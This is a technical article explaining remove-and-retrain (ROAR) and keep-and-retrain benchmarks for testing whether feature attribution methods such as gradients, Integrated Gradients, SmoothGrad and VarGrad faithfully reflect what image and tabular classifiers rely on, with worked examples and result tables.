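# Remove-and-retrain benchmarks for the faithfulness of feature attributions

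## Feature attributions and the problem with testing them by deletion

Remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, is a benchmark for feature attribution methods, which score how much each part of an input, such as a pixel or a word, mattered to a machine-learning model's prediction. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed deleting the parts that a method scores highest, training a new model on what is left, and treating a large fall in accuracy as a sign that the scores were good. They meant it to fix an older test, which deletes the same parts but takes less compute because it doesn't retrain the model. Most of the evidence on ROAR dates from before 2025 and comes from models much smaller than those now in use, so a ranking of attribution methods that held for an image network designed in 2015 may not hold for a current system.

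### What an attribution is, and when it is faithful

A model can turn an input with many features into a number, such as the score for the class "cat". An attribution method takes such a model and one input and returns a number for every feature. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes this as dividing up the credit or blame for a single prediction. The numbers for one input form an attribution map, which for images is usually shown as a heatmap over the picture.

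In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) used a photograph of a cat and a dog. Their map for the class "tiger cat" highlights the cat, and their map for "boxer" highlights the dog. A finer-grained version also picks out the cat's stripes, which help tell a tiger cat from other cats.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes a network trained to predict what kind of answer a question calls for. Given "how many townships have a population above 50?", the network predicted a number, and the words "how many" had high attribution scores, as expected. Given "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish?", it correctly predicted a yes-or-no answer, but "charles" was among the words with high scores.

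Faithfulness is how far an attribution map reflects what the model actually relied on, sensible or not. A first name has no bearing on what kind of answer a question needs, but the second map is still faithful if the network had learned an accidental link between "charles" and yes-or-no questions. The flaw is then in the network. The map is wrong if the network ignored the name. Samek, Binder and colleagues make the same point with a handwritten 3 in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015). The empty space on the left, where an 8 would have strokes, is part of the evidence that the digit is a 3, so a map that neatly covers the ink may look right but explain little.

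Nobody can settle the "charles" case by looking up the answer. As Hooker and colleagues point out, if we knew what was important to the model, we wouldn't need to estimate it. Sundararajan and his co-authors reported that no empirical test they could think of could tell apart errors caused by altering the data, by the model and by the attribution method. They turned to axioms, which are properties any reasonable method should have. Axioms rule out some methods but don't narrow the choice to one, and commonly used methods still disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite measurements by Krishna and colleagues across six methods and four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean the same order of features, 0 no relation). The survey concludes that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

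### The methods that recur

Seven methods recur in the studies of ROAR. The simplest is the **gradient**, the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, which measures how sensitive the score is to a very small change in that pixel. It fails where the score has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though increasing x is what raised the output from 0 to 1.

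**Integrated Gradients**, their remedy, needs a reference input x′ that stands for the absence of any feature: a black image for pictures, an all-zero word vector for text. (Many papers call it a baseline.) The method moves in a straight line from the reference input to the real one and accumulates the gradient on the way:

$$e_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

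In the example, with x′ = 0 and x = 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. Its average is 1/2, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the whole change in output. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′). But a feature equal to its reference value scores zero. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) points out that with a black reference image, purely black pixels always score zero, however much the network relies on them.

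Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced **Guided Backprop** in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014). It computes a gradient backwards through the network but blocks negative signals at every ReLU, a unit that passes positive values on and turns negative ones into zero. The maps look sharp but, as the inventors note, are no longer true gradients. Sharpness turned out to be poor evidence of faithfulness. In *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights of an image network with random ones, block by block from the output down, and compared the maps before and after on 200 images. The Guided Backprop maps did not change, even though the network had lost what it had learned.

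**SmoothGrad** starts from the observation by Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, that gradients can swing sharply between two images that look identical to a person. It adds random noise to the input, computes a map for each of n noisy copies and averages them:

$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} M(x + g_j), \qquad g_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

The map M can come from the plain gradient or from another method, such as Integrated Gradients. **SmoothGrad-Squared** squares each noisy map before averaging. Hooker and colleagues describe it as an unpublished variant that is the default in the released SmoothGrad code. **VarGrad** takes the variance of the noisy maps instead of their mean. The mean of the squares equals the variance plus the square of the mean, so VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared give nearly the same scores wherever the noisy scores average close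 to zero.

**Grad-CAM**, the method in the cat-and-dog example, uses the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, which are coarse grids (14 by 14 in some common networks) that respond to patterns in the image. It weights each map by the average gradient of the class score over that map, adds the weighted maps, and sets negative totals to zero. The result is a blurry patch when enlarged to the size of the image.

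The gradient, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backprop and SmoothGrad give signed scores, while SmoothGrad-Squared, VarGrad and Grad-CAM never go below zero. Guided Backprop can give negative pixel scores because its last backward step passes through the first layer's filters, which have weights of both signs. The sign matters because a deletion test uses only the order of the features. A pixel that scores −0.9 comes last in a ranking by signed value and near the top in a ranking by absolute value. Smilkov and colleagues found that whether signed or absolute values work better depends on the data. Where digits are always white on black, a positive gradient is a positive signal for the class. In photographs, a dark ball on a bright background gives a negative gradient and a white ball on a dark background gives a positive one, and absolute values gave clearer maps.

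### Deleting features from the input of a fixed model

The older deletion test removes features from a trained classifier's input, in the order the attribution map ranks them, and measures how far the class score falls. Samek and colleagues divided each image into patches of 9 by 9 pixels and ranked them from most to least relevant. They replaced the patches with random values one at a time, in that order, up to 100 patches, or 15.7% of the image. They then averaged the drop in the class score across all the steps and over 5,040 images from each of three datasets, repeating the process ten times to reduce the effect of randomness. As a control, they also replaced patches in a random order that ignored the model. If a map is good, the score should fall much earlier than it does with the random order. The test requires no retraining and no human judgement about what the map should show.

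The weakness of the deletion test is that a photograph with squares of coloured static in it resembles nothing in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues objected that the score may drop simply because the network never met such images in training, whether or not the missing patches mattered. This kind of difference between training and test data is called distribution shift. One of Samek and colleagues' own results shows how it can disturb such a comparison before any deletion takes place. They tested a classifier trained on the MIT Places photographs on two sets of images. On the Places images, the gradient-based order was at first clearly better than the random order. On SUN397, a different collection of scenes, it was worse than random, which they attributed to those images lying outside the classifier's training data.

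A random control ranking solves part of the problem, since it shows how much damage 100 randomly placed patches of static do. It would solve the whole problem only if static were equally harmful wherever it was placed, and there is no reason to expect that.

Hooker and colleagues measured how large the effect can get using ResNet-50, a widely used image network, and ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million training photographs in a thousand classes. The network reached 76.68% accuracy on intact test images. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each test image with the average colour, its accuracy fell to about 0.5%, where blind guessing gives 0.1%. (The value that replaces a removed feature is called the fill value.) They then made the same change to the training images and trained new networks on them from scratch. These networks averaged 63.53% accuracy over five runs on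 test images altered in the same way.

No attribution method was used to choose those pixels. Deleting them lowered accuracy by about 76 points without retraining and about 13 points with it, so about five sixths of the apparent damage disappeared once a network had learned that the average colour carries no meaning. Hooker and colleagues concluded that, without retraining, one cannot separate the quality of a ranking from the damage done by the alteration itself.

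Hooker and colleagues altered 90% of each image, while Samek and colleagues, whose test they criticise, altered 15.7%, and a milder alteration should produce a milder shift. The figures show that a steep fall can be mostly artefact. Finding out whether the difference between two particular maps in the older test is also artefact would take a comparison with and without retraining.

### What limits a retrained model

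Retraining changes what the accuracy figure measures. A fixed model's accuracy depends on how that model reacts to odd input, whereas a retrained model's accuracy depends on how much the altered images still reveal about the class. Mutual information puts a number on the second quantity. For two variables X and Y it is the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y, in bits:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X), \qquad H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

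Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y beforehand and H(Y | X) is what remains, on average, once X is known.

Suppose a dataset holds equal numbers of cats and dogs, and the only usable feature is whether the animal has stripes. 90% of the cats and 10% of the dogs have them. Without that feature, the uncertainty about the class is 1 bit. If an animal has stripes, the chance that it is a cat is 0.9, and the remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. The remaining uncertainty is the same if it has no stripes, so the mutual information between stripes and class is about 0.53 bits. The best possible rule is to call every striped animal a cat and every other animal a dog, which is right 90% of the time. A larger network or longer training cannot improve on that, because the model has no other information about the class.

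Deleting the stripes leaves only the shape of the ears, which matches the class 60% of the time. The mutual information falls to about 0.03 bits and the maximum accuracy to 60%. Deleting the ears as well reduces these to zero bits and 50%, which is chance.

The same reasoning applies to ImageNet. Identifying one of a thousand equally common classes takes log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives the minimum information required for a given accuracy, which is roughly 5.4 bits for 63.53%. So the random tenth of the pixels that remained still held more than half of the information needed to identify the class. High accuracy after retraining proves that the information is still there, but low accuracy doesn't prove that it is gone, because the model may not have learned to use it.

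Hooker and colleagues suggest that redundancy is the likely reason so few pixels are enough. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are correlated, so the same information about the label appears in many places. Redundancy also makes any test that retrains harder to interpret. Suppose the cat's stripes show on both its flank and its tail, but the original model uses only the flank. Deleting the flank would ruin that model's predictions, but the mutual information would stay at 0.53 bits and the ceiling at 90%, and a newly trained model could reach that ceiling by using the tail.

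## The remove-and-retrain procedure and its test on data with known answers

For images, the remove-and-retrain procedure of Hooker and colleagues has six steps:

1. Train a model on the original training images.
2. Use that model to compute an attribution map for every training image and every test image.
3. Rank the pixels of each image from highest to lowest score and replace the top 10% with the per-channel mean, which is the average red, green and blue value. Make four more copies of the data in the same way, with the top 30, 50, 70 and 90% replaced.
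4. For each copy, train a new model of the same architecture on the altered training images, starting from random weights.
5. Measure the new model's accuracy on the altered test images.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 five times and average the results, because two training runs on the same data end in slightly different models.

The lower the accuracy at a given level of removal, the better the method's score. All the maps come from the original model.

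An attribution map explains the score of one class, so the procedure must specify which. In the pseudocode in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2026), every map explains the class that the original model predicts, for both training and test images. This is the usual choice. Using the correct class instead would require the test labels, and the pattern of deleted pixels would then depend on the label that the new model has to predict. The drawback of using the predicted class is that when the original model misclassifies an image, the map explains the score of the wrong class.

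### Control rankings and keep-and-retrain

Accuracy figures from ROAR need a baseline for comparison, so Hooker and colleagues use two control rankings that ignore the model. In the random ranking, every pixel has the same chance of removal. The other ranking uses a Sobel filter, a small fixed grid of numbers that detects sharp changes in brightness, and so ranks edges highest. Many attribution maps look like outlines of objects, and the Sobel ranking tests whether a method does better than simple edge detection. They hold that any method should outperform both controls. Sarpong and Commey set a stricter standard, that removal guided by a faithful map should reduce accuracy substantially more than random removal does. With 90% of ImageNet pixels removed, accuracy was 65.94% under the Sobel ranking, 2.4 points higher than under random removal, so random removal was the harder control to beat.

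Keep-and-retrain (KAR) reverses the deletion: it keeps the highest-scored pixels, replaces all the others with the mean, and retrains. Higher accuracy then indicates a better ranking. For a random ranking, keeping 10% of the pixels is the same as removing 90%, and the two ImageNet accuracies are nearly equal (63.60% and 63.53%).

Hooker and colleagues called keep-and-retrain (KAR) "a poor discriminator between estimators". Across methods, accuracy ranged from about 53% to 71% when they kept only the top 10% of ImageNet pixels, and from about 10% to 70% when they removed the top 90%. They concluded that choosing pixels to keep is easier than choosing pixels whose removal does the most damage.

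Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, object that this comparison mixed signed maps with maps that never go below zero. Deleting by signed score leaves strongly negative pixels in place, and those pixels can still reveal the class, so signed maps do badly under ROAR and the spread widens. They ran both tests on three signed methods (the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients) with 90% of pixels removed. On STL10 photographs, the best and worst methods were 11.6 points apart under KAR and 5.2 under ROAR. The gaps were 11.3 and 10.1 on CIFAR-10 photographs, and 4.6 and 8.1 on MNIST's handwritten digits. These results are enough to reject the general verdict that KAR is a "poor discriminator", but not to show that it discriminates better than ROAR. Cai and colleagues also count it in KAR's favour that Integrated Gradients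 came first on all three datasets, as they expected from its theory. This argument is weaker, because a benchmark chosen for ranking the expected method first can't then be evidence for that method.

### How to read a fall in accuracy

Hooker and colleagues concede that the retrained model is not the model being explained, and they defend the score by going through the possible outcomes. If accuracy falls further than it does under random removal, they think it very likely that the removed pixels informed the original model, and they count the result as evidence that the map is faithful.

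If accuracy holds up after retraining, there are two possible reasons. The removed pixels may have been useless to the model, in which case the map should not have ranked them highly. This includes features that carry information about the label in a form the model can't use. For example, a linear model gets nothing from a feature whose middle values indicate one class and whose extremes on both sides indicate the other. Removing that feature and retraining leaves accuracy unchanged, which the paper treats as the correct result. The other possible reason is that the removed pixels were redundant with those that remain, and then a good map and a bad one can produce the same flat accuracy curve.

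### Sixteen features, four of them informative

To check that ROAR can recognise a bad ranking, Hooker and colleagues built a dataset in which they knew the right one. Each example has 16 features, and the following formula generates it:

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10}, \qquad y = (z > 0)$$

The label y depends only on whether the random number z is positive. Only the first four of the 16 entries in the vector **a** are non-zero, so z affects only four features. All 16 features share the random noise η, in proportions set by the vector **d**, and this noise is about ten times larger than the signal. The term ε adds a little more noise. The vectors **a** and **d** are drawn once for the whole dataset, while z, η and ε change from example to example.

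They fitted a least-squares model, which predicts the label from a weighted sum of the features, and deleted features in three orders: the true order of importance, a random order, and the true order reversed. The reversed order is the worst possible ranking because it puts the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy under the reversed order fell quickly, so a completely wrong ranking would have scored well on the older test. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until all 12 uninformative features, 75% of the total, had been deleted.

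Simple numbers in place of the random weights show where the difference comes from. Let **a** be 1 for each of the four informative features, and let **d** be 1 for every feature except one of those four, where it is −1. The least-squares weights are then proportional to 0.875 for three of the informative features, 1.125 for the fourth, and −0.125 for each of the other 12. Those 12 contain no trace of z, but they do contain η, and the model subtracts a little of each so that the shared noise cancels. What remains is 0.375z plus a small residue of ε. Two normally distributed quantities with correlation ρ have the same sign with probability

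$$1 - \frac{\arccos \rho}{\pi}$$

which gives this model an accuracy of about 85%.

Deleting the 12 uninformative features from the fixed model stops η from cancelling. This leaves 1.5η against 0.375z in the weighted sum, and accuracy drops to about 58%. A refitted model reaches about 83% because it can cancel η using only the four informative features, one of which carries η with the opposite sign. Losing the information in the deleted features therefore accounts for only two points of the drop, and most of the rest occurs because the fixed weights cancel η only when all the features are present.

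The older test is partly right here, because the fitted model does use the 12 features even though they carry no information about the label on their own. The reversed ranking is still a bad account of that model, since deleting a single informative feature from it (weight 0.875) lowers accuracy to about 60%, nearly as large a drop as deleting all 12 uninformative features causes. The term "uninformative" describes the data in this test but fits the model only roughly.

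### How redundancy delays the fall

In the same data, redundancy hides much of the effect of a correct ranking until the last informative feature is removed. The four informative features all carry z, each with its own small noise. Deleting them one at a time, as a perfect attribution method would, and refitting the model each time lowers accuracy from 85% to 83%, 80%, 74% and finally 50%, which is chance. The first three deletions together lower accuracy by about 11 points, and the fourth lowers it by another 24. With 16 features, removing 10% means removing one or two, so even a perfect ranking would lower accuracy by only two to five points at that level. At 30%, it would have removed all four informative features and brought accuracy down to chance.

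Exact copies are worse, because if ε were zero, a model could cancel η and recover the sign of z perfectly from any one of the four features. Accuracy would then stay at 100% until all four were removed. Hooker and colleagues accept this limitation and respond by measuring accuracy at several levels of removal and looking for the sudden drop that should appear once the whole redundant set is gone.

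This works if the ranking places all the copies near the top. A faithful map may not, because the model may rely on only one of them. In the striped cat example, a faithful map of the model that uses only the flank gives the tail a low score, so the retrained model's accuracy stays at 90%. A less faithful map that marks both places would lower accuracy to 60% and get a better ROAR score. KAR avoids this problem, since keeping the flank alone is enough for 90%. But keeping the tail alone is also enough, so a map that wrongly marks the tail would get the same KAR score as the correct one.

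### Models that ignore some of their inputs

Hooker and colleagues make one exception for models that leave out part of the input by design. Their example is a decision stump, a classifier that splits the data once on a single feature, in a dataset where either of two features, A and D, is enough for the classification. If the stump uses A, a perfect attribution gives A all the credit and every other feature zero. ROAR deletes A, the retrained stump switches to D, and accuracy doesn't change. If D is ranked last among the zeros, accuracy doesn't drop until every feature has been deleted. With 16 features, a random ranking deletes both A and D by the halfway point in about 23% of draws, so it can score better than the perfect attribution.

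The authors suggest two remedies, either masking the features that the model is known to ignore before retraining, so that the new model can't use them, or recomputing the scores after each retraining. They also mention models trained with L1 regularisation, a penalty that pushes many weights to exactly zero. They consider neither remedy necessary for ordinary linear models and deep networks, because every feature can contribute to the prediction.

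Cai and colleagues point out that standard learning theory doesn't guarantee that a trained network will use all the relevant features in proportion to their importance, and that redundancy can leave some informative features unused. If so, a deep network trained on redundant data may behave somewhat like the stump. The 16-feature test can't show how much, because a least-squares model gives weight to all the copies.

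### DiffROAR and BlockMNIST

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, brought the question of known answers closer to real image networks. They tested the assumption behind gradient maps, that pixels with larger gradients (ignoring sign) matter more to the prediction than pixels with smaller ones. Their score, DiffROAR, compares the two ends of the ranking after retraining:

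$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{Acc}(\text{top } k\% \text{ kept}) - \text{Acc}(\text{bottom } k\% \text{ kept})$$

The first term is KAR at level k. Keeping the bottom k% means removing the top (100 − k)%, so the second term is ROAR at a removal level of 100 − k. A positive score means that the highest-ranked pixels are more informative about the class than the lowest-ranked ones, and a negative score means the reverse. A random ranking scores zero on average, so the measure has a built-in control. Shah and colleagues justify retraining by arguing that similar architectures tend to learn similar classifiers.

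They ran the test on four image datasets and averaged five runs at each level. For small fully connected networks on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the score was positive at every level below 100%. On Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the same kind of network did no better than random. Residual networks (the family that includes ResNet-50) had negative scores on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet whenever k was below 40%, so the pixels with the largest gradients were worse evidence of the class than those with the smallest.

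Adversarial training trains a network on images that an attacker has altered slightly, within a set limit, to cause errors. On SVHN at k = 10%, adversarially trained networks scored roughly 10 to 30 points higher than standard ones. Their scores were also consistently positive on the other datasets, and they rose further when the limit on the attacker's changes was larger. Scores without retraining showed a similar pattern but were less consistent across architectures, especially when few pixels remained, where the distribution shift is largest.

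DiffROAR alone can't prove that the gradients are at fault, because nobody knows which pixels a network uses on real photographs, so Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST. Each image has two square blocks, one above the other. One block holds a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other holds the same meaningless pattern of lines in every image. The digit appears at the top or the bottom at random. Both standard and adversarially trained networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the meaningless block left their predictions unchanged on almost every image. This shows that the networks themselves, and not just the labels, depend on the digit.

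The gradients of the standard networks nonetheless highlighted both blocks, while those of the adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit. In BlockMNIST-Top, a variant where the digit is always at the top, the gradients of standard networks highlighted the correct block. Shah and colleagues call the failure feature leakage, meaning that a gradient map for one image also highlights the places where the evidence appears in other images. They proved that it happens in a simplified case with ten blocks, where the signal is in one of the first five. For an idealised network with one very wide hidden layer, the gradient is equally large on all five possible positions and zero on the rest.

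The retraining test and the test with known answers agree in this case. The gradients of standard networks do poorly on both DiffROAR and BlockMNIST, and those of adversarially trained networks do well. The agreement is indirect, because the BlockMNIST test compared the maps with the digit's known position and did not retrain a model. It also covers only one attribution method, the plain gradient.

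### Planted answers in recent work

The features that generated the label can differ from the features the model uses, as with the 12 noise-cancelling features in the 16-feature test. People call both sets the ground truth of an explanation, but Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish them. Faithfulness concerns the features the model uses. *XAI-Units* (2025), a collection of tests for attribution methods, similarly objects to planting answers in the data alone, because an imperfectly trained model may not follow them. Its tabular tests pair each synthetic dataset with a handcrafted model of perfect accuracy, so that the answer is known for the model too.

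Miró-Nicolau and colleagues keep the trained model and directly measure how much it relies on each part of the input. They regenerate a synthetic input without one component, such as the wings of a drawn bird, and treat the change in the model's output as that component's true importance. Because they control how the data are made, they can remove a part without leaving a patch of grey or static behind. This deals with distribution shift on synthetic data without any retraining, and they found significant limitations in the nine attribution methods they tested. The approach can't be used on ordinary photographs, where ROAR is supposed to work.

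These studies test attribution methods rather than ROAR itself. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, comes closer to checking the benchmark by applying both a planted-feature test and ROAR to the same five methods, though on different data. The planted-feature test uses three synthetic tables with 20 features each, five or six of which determine the class. The ROAR test uses two real tables, one on adults' incomes and one on credit card defaults. The methods include LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input; SHAP, which divides credit among the features by a rule from game theory; and the gradient multiplied by the input. AGOP-IxG, Katakam's own method, does the same multiplication after filtering out directions in which the model's gradients are rarely large.

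| Method | Rank correlation with planted scores, linear task (higher is better) | ROAR area, income (lower is better) | ROAR area, credit (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.4005 | 0.3787 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.3951 | 0.3743 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.3974 | 0.3755 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.559 | 0.3940 | 0.3813 |
| Gradient × input | 0.521 | 0.3942 | 0.3834 |

The ROAR area is the area under the accuracy curve from 0 to 50% removal. On the income data, the methods rank in nearly the reverse of their order on the planted data, with Integrated Gradients first and AGOP-IxG last. On the credit data, the ranking is close to the planted one, except that AGOP-IxG drops to third. The differences are tiny on both datasets. If removing features had not reduced accuracy, the area on the income data would have been about 0.4075, so even the best method lowered average accuracy by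 less than three percentage points. Katakam concludes that all five methods find comparably important features on the real tables.

He attributes the low rank of AGOP-IxG to a difference in what the two tests measure. The planted test checks the scores for each record. His version of ROAR averages the scores over all records and deletes the same columns from every row, whereas Hooker and colleagues delete different pixels from each image. His explanation is plausible, but he invented the method and so has an interest in it, and the data are also consistent with redundant columns having flattened the ROAR curves. Running ROAR on the synthetic tables, where the answers are known and the redundancy can be set by hand, would distinguish between the two explanations.

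## Results on image classifiers: many methods no better than random

Hooker and colleagues compared attribution methods with the random and Sobel control rankings on three photo datasets: ImageNet, Food-101 (75,750 training images of dishes in 101 categories) and Birdsnap (47,386 training images of birds in 500 categories).

Hooker and colleagues used ResNet-50 throughout, both as the model to explain and the model to retrain. Three of the methods compute a single map per image: the gradient, Integrated Gradients (25 steps from a black reference image) and Guided Backprop. They also combined each of these with SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, using 15 noisy copies of every image. With the controls and some squared maps, they had 18 rankings. Removing and keeping pixels at five levels on three datasets produced 540 altered datasets, and they trained five networks on each.

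The table gives the average test accuracy, in per cent, after they removed the 90% of pixels that each ranking put highest.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Food-101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| Random | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Sobel filter | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| Guided Backprop | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 |
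| SmoothGrad-Squared on gradients | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad on gradients | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |

Higher accuracy after removal indicates a worse ranking. Removing 90% of the pixels leaves the retrained network with only the 10% ranked least important. If the ranking is good, those pixels are of little use and accuracy drops sharply. On Birdsnap, networks retrained on the 10% of pixels that Integrated Gradients ranked lowest reached 60.30% accuracy, while networks retrained on a random 10% reached only 38.12%. The pixels that Integrated Gradients ranked lowest therefore carried more usable information about the bird than randomly chosen ones.

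All three single-map methods do worse than both controls on every dataset at this level. The gap varies by dataset, with Integrated Gradients 4.7 points worse than random on ImageNet, 12.5 on Food-101 and 22.2 on Birdsnap. The three methods score within 3.6 points of each other on ImageNet, 5.2 on Food-101 and 4.2 on Birdsnap, although their formulas differ a good deal.

Hooker and colleagues write that these methods do worse than random at every level of removal, but their figures contain a small exception. With only the top 10% of pixels removed, Guided Backprop lowered accuracy slightly more than random removal did on all three datasets (72.29% against 72.65% on ImageNet, 80.06% against 80.66% on Food-101, and 58.47% against 60.11% on Birdsnap). From 30% upwards it lowered accuracy less than random removal did, so the exception doesn't show that the method works. But the evidence against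 it is weaker for the top-ranked pixels, the part of a heatmap people usually look at. At 10% removal, all three methods are within five points of random.

The same three methods appear to work when the model is not retrained. Accuracy falls quickly as their top-ranked pixels are removed, much as it did for the reversed ranking in the 16-feature data, so the older deletion test alone would have given no reason to doubt them.

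The gaps are too large to be explained by chance variation between training runs. On ImageNet, the random ranking gave 63.53% accuracy with a margin of 0.13 across the five runs, and the gradient's accuracy is more than three points higher. However, Hooker and colleagues computed all the maps for a dataset from one stored network, so their repetitions measure how much the retrained networks vary, but not how much the maps would change if the original network were trained again.

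### Why averaging helps only after squaring

SmoothGrad makes the gradient and Integrated Gradients worse under ROAR, although people often prefer its maps because they look cleaner. On Birdsnap, accuracy after removing the 90% of pixels ranked most important was 65.02% for SmoothGrad on gradients, against 56.08% for the plain gradient. On Food-101 the figures were 83.14% and 78.36%. In both cases, the network retrained with only the tenth of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked least important lost less than two points of its accuracy on intact images, even though SmoothGrad took fifteen times the computation of the plain gradient.

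Guided Backprop is the exception, since SmoothGrad improved it on all three datasets. On Birdsnap, accuracy after retraining fell from 59.76% to 47.71%. The combination beat random removal at the 10% and 30% levels but did worse at 70% and 90%. Hooker and colleagues' summary that SmoothGrad degrades accuracy less than a random guess is therefore too strong for this combination at low levels of removal.

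SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared can rank the same two pixels in opposite orders. Suppose that over four noisy copies of an image, pixel A has gradients of 3, −3, 3 and −3, and pixel B has a gradient of 1 every time. SmoothGrad takes the mean, which is 0 for A and 1 for B, so B ranks higher. SmoothGrad-Squared takes the mean of the squares, which is 9 for A and 1 for B, so A ranks higher. VarGrad also ranks A higher, since the variance is 9 for A and 0 for B. Plain averaging pushes a pixel like A towards the middle of the ranking because its positive and negative gradients cancel.

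Hooker and colleagues observed that for many images the mean gradient is much smaller than the mean squared gradient, which suggests that pixels like A are common. This does not explain why a new network would most need the pixels with large, unstable gradients.

When ImageNet pixels were removed in the order given by SmoothGrad-Squared on gradients, accuracy was 69.35% after 10% removal, 60.28% after 30%, 41.55% after 50%, 29.45% after 70% and 11.09% after 90%. With random removal, it fell from 72.65% to 63.53% over the same range. The method's advantage over random was about 3 points at 10% removal and 52 at 90%, so its reputation rests mainly on results with most of the image removed.

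The choice of single-map method to average also matters. Gradients gave the best results on ImageNet and Food-101, Guided Backprop gave the best on Birdsnap (5.20% accuracy with VarGrad after 90% removal), and Integrated Gradients came last on all three. The Birdsnap result is awkward because Adebayo and colleagues had found that randomizing a network's trained weights doesn't change its Guided Backprop maps. Adding noise and taking the variance may bring out a dependence on the weights that the plain map lacks, or ROAR may give its best score to a map that reflects the picture more than the model. The Birdsnap results don't settle which is right.

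Hooker and colleagues also tested squaring the scores without averaging, which ranks pixels in the same order as absolute value does. All three single-map methods improved and became slightly better than random. Guided Backprop gained 8.43 points at 90% removal. On ImageNet, a gain of that size would lower its accuracy to about 62%, just under the 63.53% of random removal. Hooker and colleagues concluded that the size of a score may be far more informative than its sign.

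Squaring alone thus moves the result from worse than random to slightly better than random, but most of the drop to 11% also requires averaging over noisy copies. SmoothGrad, which averages without squaring, does badly.

Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad appear to remove whole objects from the images, while the other methods remove more scattered pixels and leave much of the object recognisable. Neither formula explicitly favours compact regions, so they called this behaviour emergent and left its cause to future research. The observation matters for interpreting the scores because a ranking can do well under ROAR by covering an object completely. Song and colleagues have since found that a bias towards blurry masks partly explains why some methods score better than others under ROAR.

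### The same methods under keep-and-retrain

Hooker and colleagues ran KAR on the same rankings. The next table gives the accuracy for each ranking when they kept only its top 10% of pixels. Here, higher is better.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Food-101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.60 | 68.13 | 37.24 |
| Sobel filter | 65.79 | 69.08 | 44.81 |
| Gradient | 67.63 | 78.82 | 57.51 |
| Integrated Gradients | 70.38 | 82.35 | 62.64 |
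| Guided Backprop | 71.03 | 77.31 | 62.59 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared on gradients | 63.25 | 73.05 | 55.32 |
| VarGrad on gradients | 53.38 | 74.24 | 55.03 |

VarGrad's 53.38% on ImageNet is probably a misprint or a failed run. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared differ by at most a tenth of a point when 30% or 50% of the pixels remain, and nothing in their formulas would explain a ten-point gap at 10%. Without that figure, the lowest KAR result on ImageNet is 62.09%, so the spread is even narrower than the 53% to 71% in the published table.

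The narrow spread of accuracies on ImageNet supports the verdict that KAR discriminates poorly, but the Birdsnap results fit that verdict less well. With a tenth of the pixels kept, Integrated Gradients reached 62.64% on Birdsnap, 25 points above the random ranking and only four points below the accuracy on intact images. Every attribution method that Hooker and colleagues tested on Birdsnap beat the random ranking by at least ten points, and their accuracies ranged from 47.76% to 65.36%. The range was wider under ROAR, from 5.20% to 65.02%, but KAR's 18-point spread and large margin over the random ranking show that it was still informative on this dataset.

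KAR and ROAR also rank the methods differently. Integrated Gradients beats both controls on all three datasets under KAR but loses to both on all three under ROAR. SmoothGrad-Squared on gradients and VarGrad are far ahead of the other methods on ImageNet under ROAR. Under KAR, however, SmoothGrad-Squared is level with random when 10% of the pixels remain (63.25% against 63.60%) and only about three points ahead when 30% or 50% remain.

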